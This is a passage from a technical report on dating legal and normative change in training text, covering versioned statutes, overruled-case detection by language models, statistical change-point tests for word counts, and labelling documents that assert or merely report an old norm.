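However, the tool contains only one version of each law, taken when Darji and colleagues downloaded the texts, so a citation from 1995 leads to the modern provision. The accuracy check also left out citations of provisions that legislators had since repealed or renumbered, the ones that matter most for finding superseded law. Renumbering can cause errors that are easy to miss. Before 2002, section 312 of the German Civil Code made contracts about a living person's estate void, but today it covers consumer contracts, so a program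 that ignores dates would link an old citation to the wrong subject.

The third step therefore needs a collection of dated versions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used one for Thailand that holds 394,943 texts of 106,041 sections, each text with the dates on which it was in effect. Britain's legislation website also publishes dated versions, with notes that list the amendments. *VersionRAG* (2025) compared 259 pairs of consecutive versions from the site. In 62% of them, the text added to the newer version mentioned an amendment with the same date as that version, so a program can often confirm a date from the notes.

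Editors usually produce such versions. In France, the *Official Journal* publishes the original law and each later amendment, but never the complete amended text. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023) explains that officials apply the amendments by hand to produce the consolidated versions on the government's website. These versions have no legal value, although most lawyers treat them as the law. An editor's mistake in one version would carry over to every document matched to it.

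If no one has compiled the old versions of a law, a developer might ask a language model to reconstruct them from the amendments. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment on German law in which the result exactly matched the correct text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. The reconstructed texts were 93 to 99% similar to the correct ones, but one wrong word can change a rule, so a lawyer needs to review them before anyone uses them to label training data.

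When a judgment gives the date of the facts, that date is usually a better choice than the date of the decision, because old law can still govern old facts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used the decision date, which a court record nearly always gives, but some of the Thai decisions rely on acts that Parliament had already repealed by the time of the ruling. The chosen date must then be applied to each citation separately. In one set of test questions by Prior and colleagues, each case depends on several provisions, at least one of which applies in an earlier version, while the others may still be current.

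The comparison should cover only the provision the document cites. *VersionRAG* gives the example of a schedule to the UK's Localism Act 2011, a file of more than 100 kilobytes. Its enacted text changed only in paragraph 38(2) between the November 2012 and May 2022 versions. Comparing whole files would flag every document that cites any part of the schedule. The program should strip out editors' notes before comparing versions, or a new note could look like a change in the law.

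### An audit of Thai court decisions

Akarajaradwong and colleagues used this method on 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts, comparing the text of the cited law on the date of each decision with its text on 1 September 2026. They found that 79,394 decisions (50.7%) cite law that has since changed. The table classifies each decision by the cited law that changed most.

| Court | Decisions | First year | Law amended | Law repealed | Changed in total |
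|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 1935 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 1998 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 2001 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 2016 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

The overall figure mostly reflects the Administrative Courts, which account for almost two-thirds of the decisions. Some of the difference between courts comes from the age of their decisions, since the Supreme Court's go back to 1935 and the specialised appeal court's only to 2016. But even among decisions from the 2010s, half cite a section that changed within five years. Only the Supreme Court's decisions from the 2020s match the current text more than 80% of the time.

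A flag doesn't show that a decision would mislead a model. One changed citation is enough to flag a decision, even if it plays little part in the reasoning. In the benchmark drawn from these courts, 71% of the items cite changed law, although 65% of the individual citations are still current. The amendment may also have changed only the wording. Models' scores fell when they were given the current text instead of the old one, but only on items where the rule had changed. The benchmark favours difficult cases that involve several provisions, so its proportions may not hold for all 156,650 decisions.

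A text that cites a repealed act is also not necessarily outdated. The new act may carry over the old rule, and the audit did not check how often this happened. Even where the rule did change, a decision is still correct for its own date, and a textbook may cite the old section only to explain the reform. A flag is best used to decide what to review. About half of the Thai decisions cite only unchanged statutes, so reviewers could concentrate on the rest, as long as they also check whether later courts have overruled the decisions they set aside.

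### Detecting overruled cases

Lawyers find overruled cases with a citator, a database that lists the later cases citing each decision and how they treated it, for example by following, criticising or overruling it. *Shepard's Citations*, the best-known American citator, dates from 1873. A developer can extract the cases that a document cites and use a citator to flag any that a court overruled after the document's date. But editors at commercial publishers compile the main citators, and the licences usually restrict reuse, so researchers have tested whether language models can find overrulings from the text of judgments.

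*LegalBench*, a 2023 collection of legal tasks, includes one of the simple early tests, in which a model must decide whether a single sentence from a judgment overrules an earlier case. Phrases such as "we overrule" often reveal the answer. The model also doesn't have to identify the overruled case, though a developer needs to know which case it was.

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) used whole judgments, with a median length of 17,607 words. Its 236 case pairs come from a list in the *Constitution Annotated*, a reference work that the Congressional Research Service maintains. The list's compilers searched for every US Supreme Court decision containing the word "overrule" and included a case only if a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled it.

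In three tasks, models received the full text of a judgment that overruled one or more earlier cases. They had to name the overruled cases, confirm a correct statement that the judgment had overruled a particular case, and reject the reverse statement that the earlier case had overruled the later one. In the last two tasks they could also answer "unknown". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

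| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the true statement | Reject the reversed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Models can reject the reversed statement by comparing the years, so they can score well on that task without understanding much of the judgment. The other tasks required them to follow the Court's reasoning. Some answers counted as wrong because they were incomplete. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier decisions, but one response named only one. Other answers named a case that the judgment discussed but did not overrule, or never mentioned at all.

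Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro could name the overruled case 73% of the time but answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs when the question supplied the right name. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. A developer choosing between them would have to decide whether unanswered questions or confident errors do more harm.

Both models did worse on older judgments. When asked to name the overruled case, GPT-5 was right for 82% of judgments since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to training data dominated by modern legal writing, but they did not test this. The oldest group contains only 17 pairs. All the models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

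For the US Supreme Court, the official list is a better tool than any of these models, but it deliberately leaves out decisions that later judgments limited or discredited without explicitly overruling them. A court may also overrule a case on only one point, so a document that cites the case for another point can still be correct.

### Asking a model whether a document is current

A developer with no record of replacements can also show a language model an old document and a newer one and ask whether the old one is still in force. In the study of 48 replaced internet standards described earlier, Shah and colleagues gave models the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, after removing sentences that mentioned the replacement. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43, Claude Opus 4.5 37 and the smaller Gemma 4 26B 31. When given the correct entry from the official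 index, each model caught 47 or 48. A lookup in that index would have caught all 48, so a model adds little to this task when a complete record exists.

Without the index, the models also wrongly labeled as replaced between 6 and 9 of 48 documents that a newer one had only updated. In every case, the two titles were nearly identical. The models missed actual replacements more often when the titles differed. Among 15 replacements with new titles, GPT-5.5 identified 13 but Gemma only 2. The models seem to have relied partly on how similar the documents looked, which could be unreliable in law because an amended regulation may keep its title, while the act that amends it can look completely different.

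A model can also appear accurate by treating everything old as outdated. In a pilot study, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 outdated citations. But when the question concerned a date before the replacement, so the old citation was correct, it also flagged 43 of 48 answers. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to 5. A developer who tests only on outdated documents would miss them.

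Results on actual regulations were worse, though the evidence is weak. Shah and colleagues also tried smaller models on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, showing them the old and new clauses together. Qwen 2.5 14B caught 13 of 42 outdated citations but also flagged 18 of 42 supposedly correct answers, while Gemma caught 9 and flagged 20. Some of those flags may have been justified, since human reviewers accepted only 23 of the 40 supposedly correct answers they checked.

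The same study tested a register that an AI system had extracted from the regulations. Reviewers checked a random sample of 34 of its links between old and new clauses and confirmed 25. In 4 of the others, the system had recorded the wrong type of change, and in the remaining 5 there was no change. The reviewers did not look for replacements that the system had missed. A developer who builds a register this way should have people check its entries before using them to remove documents or reduce their weight.

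## Finding breaks in the text with change-point tests

Registers and citators cover only recorded changes. To date other changes, including the end of most social norms, a developer can test whether the language of the documents changed at some point. In statistics, a change point or structural break is a date when the process that generates a series of data changes.

The tests need a series, meaning one or more numbers for each month or year. The simplest series is how often a phrase appears. Others are the share of judgments that cite a section, the mix of topics, or the share of documents that a classifier labels as endorsing a norm. The choice matters because a phrase count may rise when a norm changes or when the subject is in the news. Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014) give an example in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*. When Hurricane Sandy struck the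 United States in October 2012, searches for both "hurricane" and "Sandy" jumped, but only "Sandy" acquired a new meaning.

### One break

The Chow test applies when the date is known. Suppose a legislature banned a practice in 1990, and a developer wants to know whether newspapers wrote about it differently afterwards. The test fits one trend line to the whole series, then separate lines to the years before and after 1990, and compares the errors:

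F = [(S₀ − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. Each line has k parameters (two, for its level and slope), and the series has n points. A large F means that two lines fit much better than one. *Online influence, offline violence* (2019) ran this test on the daily frequency of two-word phrases on YouTube, with the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, as the known date.

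The break date for a Chow test must be chosen without looking at the data. Someone who picks the year with the biggest jump on a graph and then tests that year will find "significant" breaks far too often.

The supremum test handles an unknown date by calculating F for every candidate date and keeping the largest value. The largest of many values tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so this test has a higher critical value (the threshold for significance). It also leaves out dates near either end of the series, often the first and last 15%, where one of the two lines would be fitted to very few points.

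*Social distancing in networks* (2020) used a change-point test on an online experiment whose organisers introduced an intervention at round 21. Without being given the round, the test placed the break there in the pooled data and in every subgroup but one. Historical text is harder to test because, unlike in an experiment, several things can change at once.

### Several breaks and incoming data

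In 1998, the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding several breaks in a series. For a given number of breaks, it finds the division of the series that leaves the smallest total squared error when each segment has its own fit. A series of 40 annual figures has 9,139 possible sets of three breaks. Adding breaks never increases the error, so the method also needs a stopping rule, such as the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that penalises each extra break. *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets* (2025) instead used supremum tests to check that its breaks were more than random fluctuation.

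The user must also set a minimum segment length. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) used ten months in a study of vehicle registrations around New Zealand's Clean Car Discount, which the government introduced and later repealed. Studying such a reversal requires a method that allows several breaks, because a single before-and-after comparison mixes two regimes on at least one side of the break.

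Binary segmentation, a simpler approach, tests the whole series for one break, splits the series there if the result is significant, and repeats the test on each part until it finds no more breaks. Two breaks close together can partly cancel out in the first test, especially if the second reverses the first. *Changepoint Analysis of Topic Proportions in Temporal Text Data* (Bose and Mukherjee, 2021) describes a remedy called wild binary segmentation, which runs the test on many randomly chosen stretches of the series, some of which should contain only one break.

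Penalised search looks for all the breaks together by minimising

total cost = (sum of the segments' errors) + β × (number of breaks)

PELT ("pruned exact linear time") finds the exact minimum. It works forward through the series and discards any date that can no longer be the last break in the best solution, which makes it fast on long series. The penalty β controls how many breaks it reports. PELT does not produce p-values, the usual measure of how easily chance could produce a result.

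All of these methods analyse a finished series. A developer who adds a new web crawl every month may prefer Bayesian online detection, which keeps a running probability for each possible length of time since the last break. When a new figure arrives, the method updates these probabilities according to how well each possibility predicted it. The user must supply a model of the data and a prior chance of a break, such as 1 in 120 per month for about one break every ten years. Bose and Mukherjee think the method requires too much computation for large text collections, although summarising the text as one figure per month would greatly reduce the amount needed.

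| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Chow test | A date chosen in advance | F and a p-value for that date |
| Supremum test | A range of candidate dates | The most likely date and a p-value |
| Bai and Perron | Minimum segment length; rule for the number of breaks | A set of dates and a fit for each segment |
| Binary segmentation | A single-break test and a threshold | Dates in the order found |
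| PELT | An error measure and a penalty β | The set of dates with the lowest total cost |
| Bayesian online detection | A model of the data and a prior chance of a break | The probability, after each new figure, of a recent break |

### A test for word counts

In their basic form, these methods give every year's figure equal weight, which suits text poorly because a web collection may hold a thousand pages from 1998 and millions from 2020. *Change-Point Analysis of Textual Data* (Milošević and Perovic, 2026) proposes a statistic that allows for this difference in volume. It belongs to the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) family of tests, which add up departures from what a constant rate would predict.

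Let C_k be the number of times a word has appeared by the end of month k, and M_k the total number of words in all documents up to then. T is the last month. If usage never changed, the best estimate of the word's rate is

π̂ = C_T / M_T

and the gap between the actual and expected counts after k months is

d_k = C_k − M_k π̂

For a single tracked word, the statistic is the largest squared gap relative to its variance:

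B* = max over k of d_k² / [π̂(1 − π̂) M_k(M_T − M_k) / M_T]

If the test tracks several words together, C_k, π̂ and d_k become lists with one entry per word, and

B* = max over k of d_kᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ d_k / [M_k(M_T − M_k) / M_T], where Σ̂ = diag(π̂) − π̂π̂ᵀ

The matrix Σ̂ accounts for the words' different frequencies and for the fact that more of one word leaves less room for the others.

The correction for growing volume has two parts. Expected counts rise with the number of words, so extra text alone does not create a gap. The test also trims by words instead of by calendar time, and searches only the months for which

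ε ≤ M_k / M_T ≤ 1 − ε

If half of the text comes from the last two years, the test can still check those years for breaks. Under the basic model, the critical value depends only on ε and the number of tracked words, no matter how unevenly the text is spread over time.

Milošević and Perovic simulated a corpus in which the text did not change but the number of documents doubled about every two years. Their statistic gave false alarms in roughly 4 to 5% of runs, close to the 5% target. A rival test that compared monthly proportions gave false alarms in 13.5% of runs with its recommended calibration.

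The basic model treats every word as an independent draw, but a document that mentions "dowry" once will probably mention it again. Milošević and Perovic handle this with a bootstrap over whole documents:

1. Pool the documents from all months.
2. Draw documents from the pool at random, with replacement, keeping each one's word counts intact.
3. Deal them out to the months so that each month has its original number of documents.
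4. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat many times.

Shuffling the documents destroys any real change over time but preserves the clustering of words within each document. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled collections produce a statistic as large as the one from the real collection, the break is significant. In simulations where documents mixed several themes, this was the only calibration that kept the false-alarm rate near the target.

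The procedure assumes that document lengths have a stable distribution, but Thomas and colleagues found that web documents grew longer. It also treats documents as independent, so an article that fifty sites republish counts as fifty pieces of evidence. A developer should remove near-duplicates before running it, keeping the earliest copy.

Milošević and Perovic applied the test to 68,542 abstracts of machine-learning papers from May 2007 to January 2025, tracking the words "topic", "cluster" and "learn". Binary segmentation led to nine tests. All nine breaks were significant under the two calibrations that treat words as independent, but only four were significant under the document bootstrap: October 2016, February 2018, November 2020 and December 2022. A candidate in November 2011 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and the other four were far from significant.

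The last confirmed break comes a few days after the release of ChatGPT. Milošević and Perovic link the others to developments such as the spread of deep learning, but warn that the associations do not establish a cause. They looked for these explanations after finding the dates, and the field has some notable event every year.

### A worked example

Suppose a collection has ten years of text with 10,000 words in each. A phrase appears 20 times a year for the first five years and 40 times a year for the next five, making 300 appearances in 100,000 words, so π̂ is 0.003. After five years the expected count is 50,000 × 0.003 = 150, while the actual count is 100. The gap d₅ is therefore −50, and the statistic is

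(−50)² / [0.003 × 0.997 × (50,000 × 50,000 / 100,000)] = 2,500 / 74.8 ≈ 33.4

The statistic peaks at year five and is 22.3 in the years on either side. The break is clearly significant, because the 5% critical value for one tracked phrase is about 9 if the search leaves out roughly the first and last 15% of the words. The critical value is higher if the search leaves out less.

If the later years had 20,000 words each, 40 appearances a year would be the same rate as before. The expected count after five years would then be 100, and the statistic at year five would be zero.

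Now suppose that each document containing the phrase uses it five times. The counts then come from four documents a year before the break and eight after it, and their variance is about five times what the formula assumes. Dividing the statistic by five gives 6.7, which is below the critical value, so the break is no longer significant.

The same 6.7 would be significant if the date had been chosen beforehand, because the 5% critical value for a single preselected date is only 3.84. A developer who has even a rough date from an outside source, such as a historian or a professional code, should test that date before searching the whole series.

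### Topics and word networks

A norm can fade without any one phrase becoming much rarer, so some tests look at wider patterns. Bose and Mukherjee's method uses two-thirds of the documents to learn topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. It then looks for changes in the mix of topics in the remaining third.

In 17,645 works of English fiction from 1800 to 1922, the method found breaks in 1831, 1862 and 1908. PELT, applied to a simpler series based on the most common words, found only one break, in 1830. Bose and Mukherjee compare their dates with literary historians' boundaries: the start of the Victorian era in the 1830s, its division in the late 1860s, and the beginning of modernism in the early 1910s. The agreement is loose, since two of the three dates are several years early. Their method also found three breaks in 281,891 physics abstracts, but there was no established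 history to compare them with.

A change in topics is only an input change, meaning that different subjects come up. Novelists may write less about marriage, for example, without changing their views on it. The end of a norm is an answer change, because views on the subject itself change.

Word networks come somewhat closer by recording which words appear together. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) studies the Chinese magazine *New Youth* from 1915 to 1921, when many writers were replacing classical Chinese with everyday language. For each period, one network links any two of 200 words that occur within ten positions of each other. A second network links words that share neighbours in the first, so it can connect two words that never appear together. One part of the test looks for a change in either network, and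 another looks for a change in the relationship between the two.

The test placed the break in November 1919, a few months after the May Fourth protests that historians associate with the shift. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave a range from April 1919 to June 1920. Chen and colleagues call this a stability interval because they have not established how often such a range would contain the true date.

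The statistical evidence is weaker than the close match suggests. The researchers used a combined version of their test, which in simulations found a break in about 15% of series that had none, three times the intended rate. Their plots also show a fairly gradual shift. All the text came from one magazine, so a change of editors or contributors could have moved the estimated date of the break.

### Breaks that come from the sources

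A change in how documents were collected can look like a change in what people wrote. In three large web datasets, Thomas and colleagues found that the sharpest year-to-year change in the mix of topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular websites, as ranked by the company Alexa. The quality scores of two of the datasets stayed nearly constant over the years, so changes in filtering probably do not explain the jump.

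A developer who searched this text for the end of a norm could easily get 2017, especially if the new sites differed from the old ones in country, politics or their authors' age. Milošević and Perovic's correction would not help, because it adjusts only for the increase in the amount of text and not for a change in its kind. The developer can guard against this error by repeating the test on sites that the archive covered both before and after 2017. If the break disappears in this fixed group, it probably came from the crawl.

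Comparison with unrelated documents is another safeguard. Font-Pomarol, Piga and colleagues (2023), in *Socially disruptive periods and topics from information-theoretical analysis of judicial decisions*, examined 22,983 Spanish decisions about housing from 2001 to 2018, a period in which a financial crisis led to mass foreclosures. As controls, they used decisions about homicide and about shared ownership of buildings. They measured how much the mix of topics changed from one year to the next with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

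D = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is topic i's share of the text this year and q_i is its share last year. D is zero if the mix stays the same. Small samples distort this measure, so the researchers drew samples with the same number of words per topic for each year and each group of decisions.

Until 2012 all three groups changed at similar rates. Housing decisions then changed faster, peaking in 2016, while the controls stayed steady. One set of legal provisions also rose from 20% of citations before 2010 to more than 60% by 2016. A change in the database or in judges' general style should have affected all three groups, so the comparison makes a cause within housing law much more likely. It does not show whether that cause was new legislation, landmark rulings or public protest, all of which Font-Pomarol and colleagues discuss.

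Regular cycles can also create false breaks, for instance when a parliament passes most of its bills at the end of each session. *Statistical Impact of New York Health Legislation* (2018) removed seasonal patterns from public complaints before searching for changes to compare with health bills.

*The Case for Temporal Transparency* (2016) sorted the breaks in New York police stops by cause. It first set aside those that matched seasonal patterns or unusual events. A drop in March 2012 matched an announced policy of more training and staffing in certain areas. Three other breaks in one year matched no announcement, and the study attributed them to unannounced policy changes. That is a reasonable guess, but the breaks could have had another cause that the study did not rule out.

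### Changes without a single date

Official changes to a norm tend to appear in text as sharp breaks, while unofficial ones can take generations. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) traced 2,541 conventions of spelling and word choice in books published between 1800 and 2008. When the Royal Spanish Academy changed an official spelling, as in its 1815 switch from "quando" to "cuando", writers adopted the new form quickly. American spellings such as "center", which dictionaries promoted but no authority required, spread more slowly. The slowest changes had no authority behind them. For example, one of two interchangeable endings for a Spanish verb form fell from about 80% of uses to 20% over two centuries.

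Amato and colleagues fitted a model in which a share c of writers always uses one form. Each remaining writer follows the authority with probability γ and otherwise copies current usage. The distance between a form's current share and its final share then shrinks each year by the factor

A = (1 − c)(1 − γ)

With their fitted values, that distance halves in about 3 years for the Academy's spellings, 30 years for the American spellings and 138 years for the Spanish verb endings. Moral norms may behave differently from these language conventions, but most moral norms lack an authority that can change them on a fixed date.

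A test designed for sudden breaks will still return a date for a gradual change. The table compares the sudden doubling from the worked example with a phrase that becomes steadily more common, appearing 12 times in the first year and increasing by four appearances each year after that. Each series totals 300 appearances.

| Up to year | Statistic, sudden doubling | Statistic, steady rise |
|---|---|---|
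| 2 | 8.4 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| 6 | 22.3 | 32.1 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 28.1 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 21.4 |

The test puts the break in year five, with the same value, for both the sudden change and the steady rise, although nothing special happened that year in the steady rise. Only the shape of the peak distinguishes the two cases. It is sharp for the sudden change and nearly flat for the steady rise, so a developer should look at the whole curve as well as its maximum.

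Other methods show more clearly how uncertain the date of a break is. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, fitted separate lines before and after each possible break, so that a change of slope could count as a break. It then resampled the documents within each year 400 times and recorded how much the estimated date moved. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) gives a probability for each candidate date, and treats probability spread over neighbouring dates as a sign of gradual change. A range of years suits either result better than a single date in a register.

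### Text that moves before or after the law

Even a sharp, real break may not fall on the date when a rule changed. Writers sometimes adopt a change before it becomes official. In the years when the Spanish Academy changed its spellings, the new forms already made up 42% of uses on average. Officials may also apply a policy before they announce it. *Double Standards* (2021) studied a US policy that allowed drone strikes in Pakistan only with "near certainty" about their effects on civilians. The government phased in the policy 18 to 30 months before announcing it, so the study used a break search on strike data to check its own estimated date of July 2011.

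The wording of court decisions more often changes after the law does, because judges go on applying old law to old facts. The delay varies with the kind of case and the length of appeals. Braun (2022) analysed more than 200,000 German documents in *Tracking Semantic Shifts in German Court Decisions with Diachronic Word Embeddings* and found that new legislation can change courts' use of words quickly and lastingly. A lag of months matters little for labelling old documents, but a lag of several years would put many of them in the wrong regime.

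Researchers can exploit this looseness unintentionally. *Hypergraph Change Point Detection using Adapted Cardinality-Based Gadgets* (2024) found breaks in US case citations in 1965, 1967, 1988 and 2020. It associated the 1965 and 1967 breaks with the era of *Miranda v. Arizona*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1966, and the 1988 break with rulings from the mid-1980s. The 1965 break therefore came before the decision it was linked to, and the 1988 break came years after the rulings. The researchers had also set the program to return the top four dates, so it would have returned four whether or not the law had changed.

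*Echoes in the Sky* (2026) similarly found several breaks in the number of posts about immigration on the social network Bluesky, and noted that some fell near presidential orders. Such matches can easily arise by chance. Suppose a ten-year period has twelve evenly spaced major legal events, and a researcher accepts any break within three months of one. The accepted windows cover 72 of the 120 months, so a break placed at random would match an event 60% of the time.

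The text on both sides of a break is better evidence than a nearby event. In *Coupled Usage–Sense Processes*, Ezoe and Hisano (2026) measured how the contexts of 60 legal terms changed from one decade to the next in 100,473 US court opinions. "Expectation" changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s. Their method then retrieved typical passages from each side of the break. The earlier passages concerned "an expectation of pay or compensation", and the later ones concerned whether a defendant had "a reasonable expectation of privacy", a phrase from *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 decision on police surveillance.

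The passages make the legal explanation convincing, but the method can date the change only to within a decade or so. Its threshold for a notable shift was also low. 53 of the 60 terms passed it, and the largest of seven random values would pass it more often than not.

### Testing thousands of phrases at once

A developer who doesn't know which norms changed may want to test every common phrase. At the 5% level, 10,000 phrases with no real change would produce about 500 false breaks. The strictest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.000005. A bootstrap with 1,000 resamples can't reach that level, because its smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The developer could run far more resamples, or use a correction that limits the expected share of false breaks among those reported. Choosing a few dozen phrases in advance, with the help of a historian or lawyer,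 would take less computation.

Kulkarni and colleagues also corrected for drift in the language as a whole. For each period, they subtracted the average of all words' values from each word's value and divided by the spread, so a word stands out only if it changed more than the rest of the vocabulary. To calculate p-values, they shuffled the order of the periods many times and counted how often the shuffled series had a larger shift than the real one. Standardising should reduce false breaks from sources like the wider crawl of 2017, at least where these affect most words alike. However, shuffling treats each period as independent of the last, so a word whose value rises and falls slowly can appear to have a significant break.

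Comparing breaks across series can help identify their cause. *Most recent changepoint detection in Panel data* (2016) examined the cash holdings of many firms together. About 70% had their most recent break in 1979, when the US Federal Reserve changed how it conducted monetary policy. These firms were spread fairly evenly across industries, which suggested a shared cause. In text, a break that appears in cookery, sport and law in the same month probably comes from the collection process, while one confined to writing about tenancies is more likely to reflect a change in housing law.

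### Checking a detector against known legal dates

Law offers a way to measure how well these methods work, because its official dates can serve as an answer key. A developer could take a sample of dated amendments, hide the dates, and run the detector on documents that discuss the amended rules. Two scores would summarise the result:

precision = correct breaks / breaks reported

recall = correct breaks / real changes

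A detected break counts as correct if it falls within a fixed period of the real date, such as one year. The developer should record the typical delay between the real date and the detected break, and include rules that never changed to count false alarms. The developer must remove section numbers from the detector's input, because a repealed section's number disappearing from judgments would reveal the break even if the reasoning had not changed.

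Akarajaradwong and colleagues' Thai collection has most of what such a test needs, including questions already sorted into rule changes and wording changes. A useful detector should respond more strongly to rule changes. But the collection averages only about 1.5 decisions per section, so many sections would have too few. *Shepard's Citations* could supply the dates for overruled cases. *Measuring legal change* (2000) found *Shepard's* coding of how later courts treated a case to be quite reliable, though less so in some categories.

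No published study appears to have scored a text detector against a list of legal changes in this way. The closest studies did part of this. Amato and colleagues aligned their spelling data to the Academy's known dates and saw an abrupt shift, but did not test whether a detector could find those dates. Braun studied changes that legislation had caused. Ezoe and Hisano tested their method on artificial word histories and found the right period for all 16 abrupt changes, but they had no list of known changes against which to check the results for court opinions. Most of the other studies found breaks first and looked for legal or historical explanations afterwards.

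A good score on law would overstate how well a detector finds changes in norms, which are usually slower. Repeated surveys could provide a second test, with date ranges instead of exact dates. For example, if the register defines the end of a norm by majority approval, a detector run on American newspapers should place the end of the norm against interracial marriage near the 1990s. Until someone runs such checks, a break found only in text should enter the register with low confidence, and people should read documents from both sides of the break before changing the documents' weight in training.

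## Separating documents that assert an old rule from those that report it

A change point suggests roughly when a norm lost support, but it doesn't identify the documents that assert the norm. Newspapers from before and after the change contain defences of the old norm, attacks on it and plain accounts of it. Treating them all alike would penalise the attacks and accounts along with the defences. Norms have no official text to check documents against, so a person or a model has to judge each writer's attitude to the norm.

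### Four labels

Take the norm that married women should not do paid work. The table gives an invented example for each of four labels.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Asserts the norm | "A wife who keeps her place at the mill takes wages from a man with children to feed." |
| Presupposes it | "Miss Hall will marry in June, so the bank is advertising for a new typist." |
| Reports it | "In the 1930s, many school boards dismissed women teachers who married." |
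| Criticises it | "We train a teacher for three years and then dismiss her for marrying. It is a waste and an insult." |

A model learns to follow the norm from text that asserts or presupposes it, and learns that other people followed it from reports and criticism. The notice about Miss Hall is the hardest to find, because no sentence in it states a rule. Long documents may need several labels. For example, a history of banking that reports the norm may quote a manager's letter from 1925 that asserts it.

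A document's date is a poor substitute for these labels. Sorting by date would group a reformer who in 1910 attacked the dismissal of married teachers with the employers who dismissed them, and would count a blogger who defends the practice in 2026 as a source of current values.

Parliamentary debates show how large this error can be. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) classified 2,942 House of Commons speeches about women's political rights. In the speeches up to 1918, when Parliament first gave some women the vote, about 60% of speakers supported those rights and 30% opposed them. A developer who labelled every speech from that period as asserting the old norm would be right less than a third of the time. Opposition also continued after the law changed. It accounted for 6% of the speeches after 1950, and in 1982 one member described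 women's participation as a "screeching, squawking attack upon the male sex".

### From written definitions to a labelled corpus

The usual procedure starts with written definitions. *xList-Hate* (2026), a checklist for detecting hate speech, is a useful model because it has a separate question on whether the writer endorses a hateful message or quotes, reports, condemns or analyses it. Definitions also need rules for borderline cases. Under the instructions for the Parliament study, a procedural objection does not count as opposition to women's rights, nor a grudging acknowledgement as support.

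At least two people then label the same sample independently, and the developer measures how far they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of documents on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two annotators of the parliamentary speeches agreed on 79% of the speakers' positions and would have agreed on about 42% by chance, so kappa was 0.64.

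A low kappa may mean that the definitions are unclear or that the text supports more than one reading. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, argues that such disagreement can carry information about a text and its readers. Each person's label is therefore worth keeping as well as the agreed one.

Next, the developer compares several language models with the human sample and uses one to label a much larger set. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) did this for web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, separating "toxic" pages that promote harm from "topical" ones that discuss or report it. Two experts labelled 491 pages. GPT-4o, following the team's instructions, had a precision of 87% (the share of flagged pages the experts had labelled toxic) and a recall of 79% (the share of toxic pages it flagged). The same instructions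 worked badly with other models, one of which found only 3% of the toxic pages.

*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been insults. To avoid this while compiling a list of words that had acquired an abusive meaning, the researchers hid each word and gave the model only its dictionary definitions. A developer can't hide the wording of a whole document, but can put innocent old uses of such words in the human sample and check how the model labels them.

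Models also confuse using a phrase with mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, gave models hateful or false statements alongside replies that quoted and rebutted them. GPT-4, now an old model, mistook the quotation for the writer's own view in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. When it then had to detect harmful posts, it wrongly flagged the replies it had misread more often than those it had read correctly (16% versus 5%). Instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

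Simpler classifiers can make the opposite error. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested several on 144 short texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half the texts used a slur and half condemned it. With the slur masked, the best classifier correctly passed all 72 condemnations but also passed 14 of the 72 abusive texts.

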